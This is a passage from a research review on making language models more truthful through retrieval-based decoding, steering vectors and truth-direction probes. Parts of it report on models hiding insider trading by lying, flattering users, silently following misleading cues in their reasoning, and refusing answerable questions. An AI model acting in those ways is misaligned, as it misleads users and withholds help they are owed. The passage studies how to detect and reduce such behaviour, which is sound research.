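| Alpaca | 56.4 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Dialogue | 20.6 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Summaries | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The authors conclude that RAD uses exact matches without relying on them, and that combining exact and non-exact matches generally works best. The results are otherwise hard to interpret. On Alpaca, exact matches alone lowered the score by 1.0 and non-exact matches alone raised it by 0.2, yet together they raised it by 1.4. In dialogue and summarisation, neither kind alone beat greedy decoding, but the combination did. The two kinds could interact, since changing one token changes every later lookup, but differences this small could also be noise.

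On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B showed little or no gain in truthfulness over greedy decoding in both the ablation and the cross-task test. Its truthful rate was 58.8% with greedy decoding, 59.0% without identical windows (a difference of one answer), and 58.8% with WikiQA references. Most of the gain in truthfulness on this dataset may therefore come from repeated phrases.

The gain on WikiQA did not depend on identical windows. Non-identical windows from WikiQA's own answers gave about seven more truthful answers than greedy decoding, compared with one more when the references came from TruthfulQA. Similar wording from the same dataset may be enough on WikiQA.

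The paper doesn't report how often RAD finds any match on other tasks, which would help explain a small cross-task gain. If only a few windows pass the threshold, the method rarely acted, and a larger or more varied reference set might help. If many pass, the method acted often but achieved little, which would be a problem with the idea itself.

### Would false answers work just as well?

Neither version tests a reference set of false answers or random text. This is the most important missing control, because RAD could raise a truthfulness score for reasons unrelated to whether its references are true. The stored logits might favour short, complete sentences or cautious wording, or RAD might help by weakening the influence of the question.

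TruthfulQA's lists of true and false answers make the control easy to run. A researcher could build one table from the true answers to 100 questions and another from false answers to the same questions, matched for length. The topics and style would be much the same, so a higher score with the true answers would be evidence that their truth matters. If the false answers did equally well, the annotation would be adding nothing, and any collection of short answers might do. A third table of unrelated text of the same length could show whether the question-and-answer style matters. Most of the work would be generating and judging the extra answers.

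The difference between using true and false answers may be small, since RAD stores the model's own predictions and not the verified words. A true and a false answer to the same question often begin the same way, for example by repeating part of the question, and the stored logits are identical until the two texts diverge. After that, a false answer might well lead the model to continue in a false direction. The cross-task setting is the best place to test how much this matters. If true answers from TruthfulQA improved WikiQA results and false ones didn't, that would be much stronger evidence of transferred truthfulness than a comparison with DoLa.

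### What the follow-up tested

No group outside Deakin seems to have published a replication of CAAD or RAD. The closest follow-up is *GRAD*, from the same group, which replaces the lookup by similar text with a simple table of token pairs. For every pair of neighbouring tokens in the reference text, GRAD adds up the logits the model gave to the second token. When the model later writes the first token of a pair, GRAD raises the scores of the tokens that followed it in the reference text.

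*GRAD* presents its method as needing no annotation. Its text came from question–answer pairs in each benchmark's training data, which nobody had to label for this purpose. But many of the answers were presumably already right, so the method doesn't provide the missing control. The experiments include no deliberately false answers, no cross-task test and no direct comparison with CAAD, although *GRAD* criticises CAAD for matching contexts too coarsely. *GRAD* also warns that research built around TruthfulQA risks overfitting to a single dataset, and leaves that benchmark out.

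GRAD had one in-task gain that was too large to put down to chance. On 1,000 short factual questions from the PreciseWikiQA benchmark, it raised the share of correct answers from Llama3.2-3B, a small Meta model, from 20.5% to 27.4%. So a small table of logits can apparently help a model answer correctly more often on the task that supplied it. The two Qwen models improved by only 0.7 and 1.0 points. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 15.5% to 25.7%, so nearly all of the reduction in false answers came from answering less often. The authors interpret the extra refusals as better-judged caution, but the benchmark counts them as false refusals, meaning that the model declined a question that has an answer.

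Small tables didn't always help. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-3B hallucinated on 70.3% of the PreciseWikiQA questions it attempted. The rate was slightly higher with ten references (71.0%) and fifty (71.6%), and improved only with 100, to 67.3%.

GRAD's WikiQA results need more caution. The gains over greedy decoding were 1.0–2.2 points of T*I, similar to RAD's. But the greedy score for Qwen2.5-3B was 57.4, while the RAD paper gives 50.4 for the same model, prompt and judge. The choice of test questions probably explains the difference. Nguyen and colleagues count 633 test questions in WikiQA, whereas *GRAD* gives 6,000 and uses the first 1,000. WikiQA lists roughly ten candidate sentences for each question, so 6,000 looks like the number of question–sentence pairs. If the researchers took the first 1,000 pairs, their test covered only about a hundred questions, and the reference set of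 100 pairs covered about ten. Most candidate sentences in WikiQA don't answer their paired question, so unless the researchers filtered them out, many of the references weren't correct answers.

The strength of the push, α, may be the setting that transfers worst. GRAD worked best with α = 1 on PreciseWikiQA and α = 0.1 on WikiQA, although both contain factual questions about Wikipedia material. At α = 1, Qwen2.5-3B's T*I on WikiQA fell from 57.4 to 41.9, and at α = 2 it fell to 11.9. These tests used a table built from WikiQA itself, so the strength alone caused the drop. Someone who tuned GRAD on one task and used the same α on another without testing it could lose far more than the method ever gained.

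## Do steering vectors learned on one dataset make answers truer on another?

In tests so far, steering vectors learned from TruthfulQA have usually helped models pick the true answer from a list on other datasets. They helped much less when models wrote their own answers, and sometimes made those answers worse. A steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same way on every question, even when the wording is unfamiliar, whereas RAD can change a word only where its lookup table contains similar wording. The vector therefore has a better chance than RAD of both improving and worsening answers on a distant task.

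### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Most of this research builds on a method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The method, ITI for short, acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them, and each produces its own small activation vector. ITI has five steps:

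1. Pair TruthfulQA's questions with their listed answers. This gives 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false.
2. Run every pair through the model and record each head's activation at the last token.
3. Train a separate probe on each head with four-fifths of the pairs, and measure how well it sorts the remaining fifth. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best one sorted 83.3% correctly.
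4. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in the paper's main setting). For each, subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of this difference to the head's activation at every token.

If r is the activation that enters a layer, the attention step with ITI turns it into

r′ = r + Σ Q(h) · [a(h) + α · σ(h) · θ(h)]

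where the sum runs over the heads h. Here a(h) is the head's own output, θ(h) is the direction from false to true, and σ(h) is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Q(h) is a fixed matrix that converts the result to the size of r. The strength α is the same for every selected head, and θ(h) is zero for the others.

ITI adds one constant vector per layer, whatever the question, so a developer can store it permanently in the model. The best values of α were 15 to 20, which means the activation of each selected head moves by 15 to 20 standard deviations. Because true and false answers overlap heavily even in the best head, this moves a false answer's activation far past the true ones, which makes ITI's effect on unfamiliar text even harder to predict.

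On TruthfulQA, steering along the difference of averages raised T*I from 30.5% to 42.3%, using half of the questions for examples and the other half for testing. A random direction at its best strength reached 31.2%. The direction from the probes reached 34.8%, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the difference of averages is better for steering.

### The first transfer test

Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA vectors to three other datasets without changing any settings. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains questions from trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 school and professional subjects. They probably used about 3,000 labelled answers to learn the vectors, since they trained on half of TruthfulQA in most of the paper's experiments.

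| Target task | Unsteered (%) | With ITI (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 50 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 50 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 25 |

All three scores are based on how the model ranked answers it was given. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the researchers took the correct answer from the dataset and asked GPT-4 for the most plausible false one. The model scored a point if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. MMLU already comes with four options per question.

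The gain on Natural Questions is too large to be due to chance. If the test covered all 3,610 questions, steering corrected about 170 more answers than it made wrong, which would be statistically significant even if it had changed the verdict on every question. But GPT-4's false answers were so plausible that LLaMA-7B did worse than a coin flip before steering, and ITI only raised it to about that level. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-7B made few errors to begin with, and ITI removed about a seventh of them.

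MMLU measures general knowledge more than truthfulness. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain on MMLU was strong because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in form and content. If so, the gain is weaker evidence that the vectors capture truth in general. The paper also doesn't repeat the random-direction control on the new datasets, where it would have been most useful.

Ranking a correct answer above a false one is easier than writing a correct one. Suppose a model gives 30% probability to its own wrong answer, 4% to GPT-4's false answer and 3% to the correct one. If steering raises the correct answer to 5%, that counts as a correction on the ranking test, but the model still writes the same wrong answer.

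### Pushing only when an answer goes wrong

ITI steers just as strongly when the model is already right. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the probes to decide when to steer. After each token, the probes estimate the probability p that the answer has gone wrong. If p exceeds a threshold, the model goes back ten tokens and rewrites them with a steering strength proportional to p.

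The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, with about 2,500 labelled TruthfulQA answers for training. The table shows the average share of probability, in percent, that the model gave to the true answers among those listed. This is again a ranking-style test, in which the model writes no free text.

| Task | Unsteered | ITI | Pushing only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (source) | 51.1 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
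| Natural Questions | 49.5 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| TriviaQA | 61.2 | 66.5 | 67.6 |

ITI gained 6.1 points on its source task and 7.0 and 5.3 points on the two target tasks, so its vectors seem to have transferred almost completely on this measure. A second group got this result with a newer model and a different score, which makes the original result more credible.

The newer method's advantage over ITI shrank from 9.4 points on TruthfulQA to 2.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA, probably because the probes are worse at recognising false answers on new datasets. Ranking tests also suit this method unusually well. The probes read each listed answer, and the method steers the model mainly on those that look false, which presumably makes them less probable. Part of the score may therefore reflect detecting falsehood in text the model didn't write. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their vectors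 capture general features of truth, but two short-answer datasets in a ranking format are limited evidence for that.

### When the model has to write the answer

*TruthFlow* (2025) reports a very different result for written answers. It steered Llama 3 using ITI learned on TruthfulQA, then scored the model's free-text answers on other datasets by the same standard of truthfulness as on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, ITI lowered the share of truthful answers from 64.0% to 58.6%. The paper also covers Natural Questions and HaluEval, and concludes that ITI transfers weakly and heavily damages the model's written answers.

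The score on TriviaQA must have dropped because steering led the model to write more false statements, or text so garbled that the judge took it for false. ITI also tends to make models evasive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 66.8% to 94.5% but cut the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 80.6%. Evasion can't explain the drop on TriviaQA, though, because evasive answers count as truthful and more of them would have raised the score.

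ITI was the rival method in that comparison, and its steering strength may not have suited Llama 3. *TruthFlow*'s own method, which trains on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and produces a separate correction for each question, raised the truthful share on TriviaQA by only 0.9 points, to 64.9%.

A small gain from another dataset's examples is more informative if the target task's own examples would have helped a lot. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the two gains in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*. They built separate ITI vectors for each dataset, using about 1,000 questions (408 for TruthfulQA), and had the model write its answers. Their score combines accuracy with truthfulness, and counts "I have no comment" as truthful but not accurate. The table shows the change from the unsteered model, in points.

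| Model | Natural Questions | SciQ (science) | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | +2.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

These figures overstate ITI's benefit, because the researchers tried five strengths and reported the one that scored best on the test questions. Even so, the average gain on the three ordinary question-answering datasets was only 0.7 points. Those vectors were learned from a thousand questions from the target task, so vectors learned on another task are unlikely to do better. Two much older models gained far more on TriviaQA (18 points for GPT2-large and 10 for GPT2-XL), so newer chat models may make fewer errors that steering can correct.

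Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained a system that writes an answer at each of the five steering strengths and picks the most credible one, or declines to answer. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, training on TruthfulQA worked poorly, while training on TriviaQA worked nearly as well as training on the target task's own examples. They suggest that TriviaQA's broad coverage of general knowledge helped. But they trained on about 4,000 questions from TriviaQA and only 408 from TruthfulQA, so the number of examples could explain the difference just as well.

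Other kinds of learned correction can fail too. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a trained adapter that alters the model's choice of tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the adapter scored below greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval. The loss on 500 HaluEval questions was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.2). The adapter isn't a steering vector, so these results provide little direct evidence about ITI. But the study's paired comparison gives a confidence interval for the loss, and the transfer results for ITI include nothing similar.

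A steering vector that helps on average often has no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, according to the review of earlier research in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Some behaviours barely respond to steering, and changing the prompt can weaken a vector that worked before. The review covers many behaviours besides truthfulness, but it suggests that steering vectors may be unreliable even without a change of dataset.

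### A learned push for diffusion models

Instead of writing from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats until the row is full. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with a module that computes a new adjustment at every step from the model's previous draft. The module was trained on the best answers to 572 TruthfulQA questions. It has more than 200 million parameters, so training it is closer to adding a part to the model than to finding a steering vector.

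On 122 other TruthfulQA questions, the module raised LLaDA's share of truthful answers from 49.2% to 57.4%, a gain of ten answers. A fixed steering vector produced a gain of one. The researchers then applied the module to five other benchmarks without retraining it, and both models did better on all five than they had without steering.

The gains are better described as improvements in general accuracy, because none of the five benchmarks measures truthfulness. They ask the model to pick the likelier cause or effect of an event, choose the ending of a story, work out which noun fills a gap, answer MMLU questions, and answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. A model can choose the wrong ending for a story without believing or asserting anything false. Each benchmark has 122 test questions, so each score has a standard error of around four points.

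The module may also have taught the models something simpler, such as how to format their answers. In a separate comparison, apparently with training on each benchmark's own examples, LLaDA's MMLU score rose from 63.9% to 95.1%, which would be extraordinary for a model of its size. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise the score to 85.2%, which also seems too high to reflect knowledge alone. If the unsteered score was low partly because of formatting, training on any short answers might have raised it, even if those answers were false.

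### Vectors from flattery and from stated confidence

A 2023 experiment computed a flattery vector for Llama-2-7B from 5,000 pairs of replies in a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. In each pair, one reply flattered the user by agreeing with their opinion and the other didn't. The replies were labeled for flattery rather than truth, and many of the opinions were political and had no correct answer. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of reply. Adding it made the model's answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions less accurate, and subtracting it made them more accurate.

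This is transfer between very different tasks, and the direction of the effect is plausible because popular myths are also things people like to hear. But the evidence is weak. A score on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and the experiment had no random vector for comparison. Many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular saying and the literal truth, so almost any disturbance to a model might make it switch from one to the other. ITI's random directions had almost no effect on the same benchmark, which counts against this explanation, although they were applied to a different model and at a different place in the network. Oddly, the flattery vector had a weaker effect on questions written to invite flattery than on TruthfulQA.

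In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) built vectors for how confident a model says it is. They gave three models competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 under 11 different instructions, some cautious and some bold. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. The method needs no annotated answers, because the model's own ratings serve as the labels.

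The vectors learned on MATH also changed confidence ratings on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on TruthfulQA was 21.9 without steering, 5.6 with the strongest downward steering and 75.7 with the strongest upward steering. Mistral-7B responded similarly. Qwen2.5-7B's average changed little, from 59.6 without steering to between 52.2 and 62.9 with it.

This is clear evidence that a vector can work on distant tasks, but the vector doesn't make answers truer. In these tests the model gave only a rating and no answer. In the Qwen model, the direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the direction that tracked whether its answers were right. A vector like this could make a model more honest about its limits if another method determined when to apply it and how strongly. Miao and Ungar built a system that does this, and it brought stated confidence much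 closer to actual accuracy, but they report that result only for MATH, the source task.

For Qwen, the weak effect on TruthfulQA seems to come from TruthfulQA itself, not from learning the vector on MATH. Its TruthfulQA ratings moved over a range of 10.7 points with the MATH vector, and 11.5 points in an earlier experiment in the same paper, which apparently used vectors learned on the same dataset they were tested on. The other two models can't safely be compared this way, because their unsteered ratings differ by 11 to 30 points between the two experiments, so the set-ups must have differed.

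### Does the source or the target matter more?

The most systematic test of this question measured whether models mention what influenced their answers, not whether the answers are true or accurate. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RAD) added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong option. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers built vectors from the difference between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't, then checked whether steering made models mention it more often. Another language model labeled the responses, typically about 280 per vector.

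Only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably. With vectors from the same dataset, it mentioned the professor 26 percentage points more often on MMLU, 10 points more on BBH (reasoning puzzles), and 6 points more on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The researchers then tried every vector on every dataset. A vector's effect on a target dataset correlated strongly with the effect of the target's own vector (0.97) and only weakly with how well the vector had worked on its source dataset (0.22). The same pattern held when they kept the dataset fixed and changed the type of cue (0.87 and 0.11).

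The figure of 0.97 is somewhat inflated because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When the researchers measured them on separate halves, the correlation fell to 0.75. They attribute most of the gap to the smaller samples. Much of the correlation probably also comes from a single case, Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where the effect was far larger than anywhere else. Still, the pattern is striking, and it resembles both the Qwen result and the flattery vector's stronger effect on the more distant task.

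If truth vectors behave the same way, a good result on a new dataset may mainly mean that the dataset is easy to steer. In this study, vectors pointing in nearly perpendicular directions had similar effects, even some that the researchers built without labelled responses. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control here too, because without one it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the examples and how much any vector of that length would have caused.

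The study also supplies the counts that RAD's evaluation lacks. On GPQA, steering led Gemma-3 12B to mention the cue in about 31 of 139 responses where it hadn't before, but to stop mentioning it in about 22. If steering had no net effect, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. On MMLU, the counts were about 46 and 5, a split very unlikely to arise by chance.

Steering made models more likely to admit following a misleading cue, but not more likely to answer correctly. On MMLU, where steering worked best, Gemma's accuracy fell by 7 points. It followed the cue about as often as before (35% of the time, up from 32%), but nearly always admitted it.

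For truth vectors, a useful next experiment would be to cross several source tasks with several target tasks, as Nguyen, Cox and colleagues did, and to score both ranked and written answers to the same questions. The small gains in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' results suggest that even vectors from the target task might fail on written answers. If they do, better or more varied examples from other tasks are unlikely to help. If they succeed where TruthfulQA's vectors fail, the source is the problem, and a different reference set might solve it.

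## Is there one truth direction for a small set to find?

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activation space that separates true content from false. If one direction worked on every task, a few examples from any task might be enough to find it, but if each task had its own, even a large reference set would be of little use on other tasks. Models appear to have both general and task-specific directions. However, finding a general one has usually taken examples from many tasks. In the most direct steering test so far, pushing a model along a general direction slightly favoured wrong answers.

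### Training on 41 datasets instead of one

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained on TruthfulQA classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly. On eight other datasets it averaged 54.4%, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was right was more accurate on those eight, at 63.3%.

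They then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested it on the same eight datasets, which come from three other tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the last column, the training data also included examples from the test datasets.

| Test dataset | TruthfulQA only | 41 datasets from other tasks | Target datasets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.4 | 63.9 | 67.3 |
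| TriviaQA | 54.7 | 71.4 | 74.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 51.3 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
| XSum (summaries) | 58.1 | 64.0 | 90.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 52.3 | 80.7 | 95.9 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag (next events) | 50.0 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 46.5 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| Average | 54.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |

Variety therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the TruthfulQA probe and one that had seen the target datasets. A simpler probe, based on the difference of averages, reached 70.5% without examples from the target tasks, and 77.1% in another model, Mistral-7B.

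The number of examples per dataset mattered much less. Ten from each of the 41 datasets did about as well as 800 from each, and those 410 answers did better than up to 800 from TruthfulQA alone. This is encouraging for small reference sets, but 410 is still 41 times as many as the ten in RAD's smallest set, and they have to come from 41 datasets. The method also needed more than these 410 labelled examples. Like Inference-Time Intervention, the probes use only selected attention heads, and Liu and colleagues chose the heads using another 100 labelled examples per dataset, or 4,100 in total.

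It is less clear that the probe learned truth. Many of the 41 datasets test something else, such as identifying the topic of a news story or whether a review is positive, so "correct" often just means that the answer fits the question. GPT-4 wrote the incorrect versions for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the summaries, as well as for several training datasets, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Garg (*How High Is 0.6?*, 2026) recommends comparing every probe with what a simple classifier can predict from the input text alone, which would help settle this. GPT-4's style can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose on SciQ and the three datasets about endings and causes, which came with their own wrong answers.

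The probe's training data included versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences, so these datasets weren't entirely new to the probe either.

### Seven tasks with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a separate probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. Three datasets tested general knowledge (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA), one tested reading, one biology, and two mathematics. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, and two other models gave similar results.

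The general-knowledge probes worked on each other's datasets, but most other pairs transferred badly. Most pairs also pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the Natural Questions and TriviaQA probes had a similarity above 0.7. When the researchers forced each probe to use as few of the model's 3,584 activation numbers as possible, most pairs shared under 15% of them.

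"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results, although the poor transfer is real. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so two probes with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common.

Combining datasets did not solve this problem. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse, even with weights apparently chosen using the seventh dataset's answers. A more complex system, with 16 small networks and a gate to choose between them, did no better than the simple probe.

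Probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh classified 34% of the wrong answers as right on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold more cautiously cut the average to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of the right answers as right.

However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven separate probes. One direction can therefore work for all these tasks, but it is hard to find without examples from the target task. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, so the shared direction may be little more than a sum of task-specific ones.

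The two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. In both, leaving out the target task lowered accuracy, but Liu and colleagues were more impressed by how much accuracy remained. They also trained on far more varied data, using 41 datasets to Azizian and colleagues' six. Their probes classified answers supplied to the model, while Azizian and colleagues' probes classified answers the model had written. Predicting a model's own mistakes may rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia.

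### Comparing directions by the scores they give

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model has some truth directions that work on nearly everything, some that work on a single kind of content, and many in between. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of these, so it may fail on other datasets even if a general direction exists.

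They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes. It gives equal weight to every dimension of the activations, including those that hardly vary and so hardly affect a probe's scores. Their alternative, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by how the activations vary on the target task:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target task's activations, which describes how much each activation varies and how they vary together. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target task's examples. It reduces to the ordinary cosine when the activations vary equally in all directions.

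Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. One probe is (1, 3) and the other is (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is

(100 − 9 × 0.01) / (100 + 9 × 0.01) = 99.91/100.09 ≈ 0.998

For a typical activation, such as (10, 0.1), the first probe gives 10.3 and the second gives 9.7. The probes differ only in how they weight the second number, which is always tiny, so they rank almost all examples the same way.

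Real activations have a similar imbalance. In Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Ying and colleagues measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the ordinary cosine between the two tasks' probes was near zero. Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

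This fit is less mysterious than it sounds. If two probes give highly correlated scores and one of them sorts the target task well, the other must also sort it fairly well. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for the two classes on the target task, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the scores follow bell curves and the classes are equally large, then AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target task's own probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both formulas level off as s grows, and they do so at similar rates:

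| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The follow-up found the same pattern in two smaller models, at other layers, and for classification tasks unrelated to truth. R² was above 0.93 every time, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

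Low ordinary cosines are therefore weak evidence that two tasks involve different notions of truth. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer (R² = 0.35). But their poor transfer scores don't depend on any cosine, so the failures to transfer between mathematics, biology and trivia still need an explanation.

The weighted cosine is also of limited use to someone with a small reference set, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the target task. Anyone who has those examples could use them directly. The weighted cosine works less well for directions based on the difference of averages, where R² fell to 0.79, and these directions are usually better for steering.

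### Where the detectors failed

To test the spectrum hypothesis, Ying and colleagues built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Most also worked on earlier tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading. The probes did barely better than guessing on two other kinds of dishonesty, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

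One of these was flattery. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction from an invented expert who preferred a particular answer. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. A probe had to distinguish these switches from cases where the expert preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising agreement.

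In the other failure, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers counted true statements as lies here, since the user had asked for false ones. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning that it ranked 72% of pairs the wrong way round. We would expect this if the activations still partly reflected literal truth and only the labels had been reversed. This failure comes partly from how the researchers defined a lie, and it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a sentence is true. The failure on flattery is more worrying, because a flattering answer can be plainly false.

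A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best single-dataset probe, including on flattery and the reversed lies. So a single direction can work on all of them. But every kind of dishonesty in the test was also in the training data, as in Azizian and colleagues' seven-task probe, so this doesn't show that the direction would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

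They also looked for domain-specific directions by elimination. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until little shared information was left. Then they trained probes on single domains. Most of the resulting directions still detected falsehood in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. In a separate test, they erased the information about one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the others. The best summary of these results is that most directions carry information about several kinds of truth but not all.

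Which kinds of statements share a truth direction can change when a developer trains a model further. Before the training that turned Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B into chat assistants, probes trained on factual and similar statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on flattery. Afterwards, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. The Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. A reference set collected for one version of a model may therefore yield a less general direction in the next.

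### A general direction that steered the wrong way

The results above all concern detection, but Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions could steer Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the elimination method to their own datasets and several older collections of factual statements, and obtained 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction.

The target task was a checked version of SimpleQA with 1,024 short factual questions. For each question, the researchers took the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type from another question, for example another person's name. They measured the gap

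log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a multiple of a direction at layer 15. A positive change means that steering made the model favour the correct answer more.

The domain-specific directions raised the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Suppose the model initially assigned the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one. Steering with an average domain-specific direction would raise that ratio to 3.15, and steering with the general direction would lower it to 2.80.

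Neither the specific directions nor the general one had much effect on questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer. The effects were largest where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the likelihood of the wrong one more.

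Steering with the direction that detected falsehood almost everywhere made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this result holds up, a probe that works across many tasks may still be a poor choice for steering.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Such a sum could work well for detecting truth but badly for steering. Suppose 14 domains have truth directions at right angles to one another, and the general direction is their sum. A probe along the sum can still separate true statements from false ones in each domain, as long as the other 13 directions add little noise. But if a researcher pushes the activations a fixed distance along the sum, they move only 1/√14, or about 27%, of that distance along the direction that matters for the current question. They also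 move along the 13 other directions, which doesn't help and may do harm.

One of those harmful directions here was probably flattery. The researchers built the general direction partly from flattery data, and the flattery-specific direction lowered the gap even more than the general one did. A general direction built only from factual datasets might well have done better on a factual test. That possibility is the main reason not to conclude that general directions can't steer.

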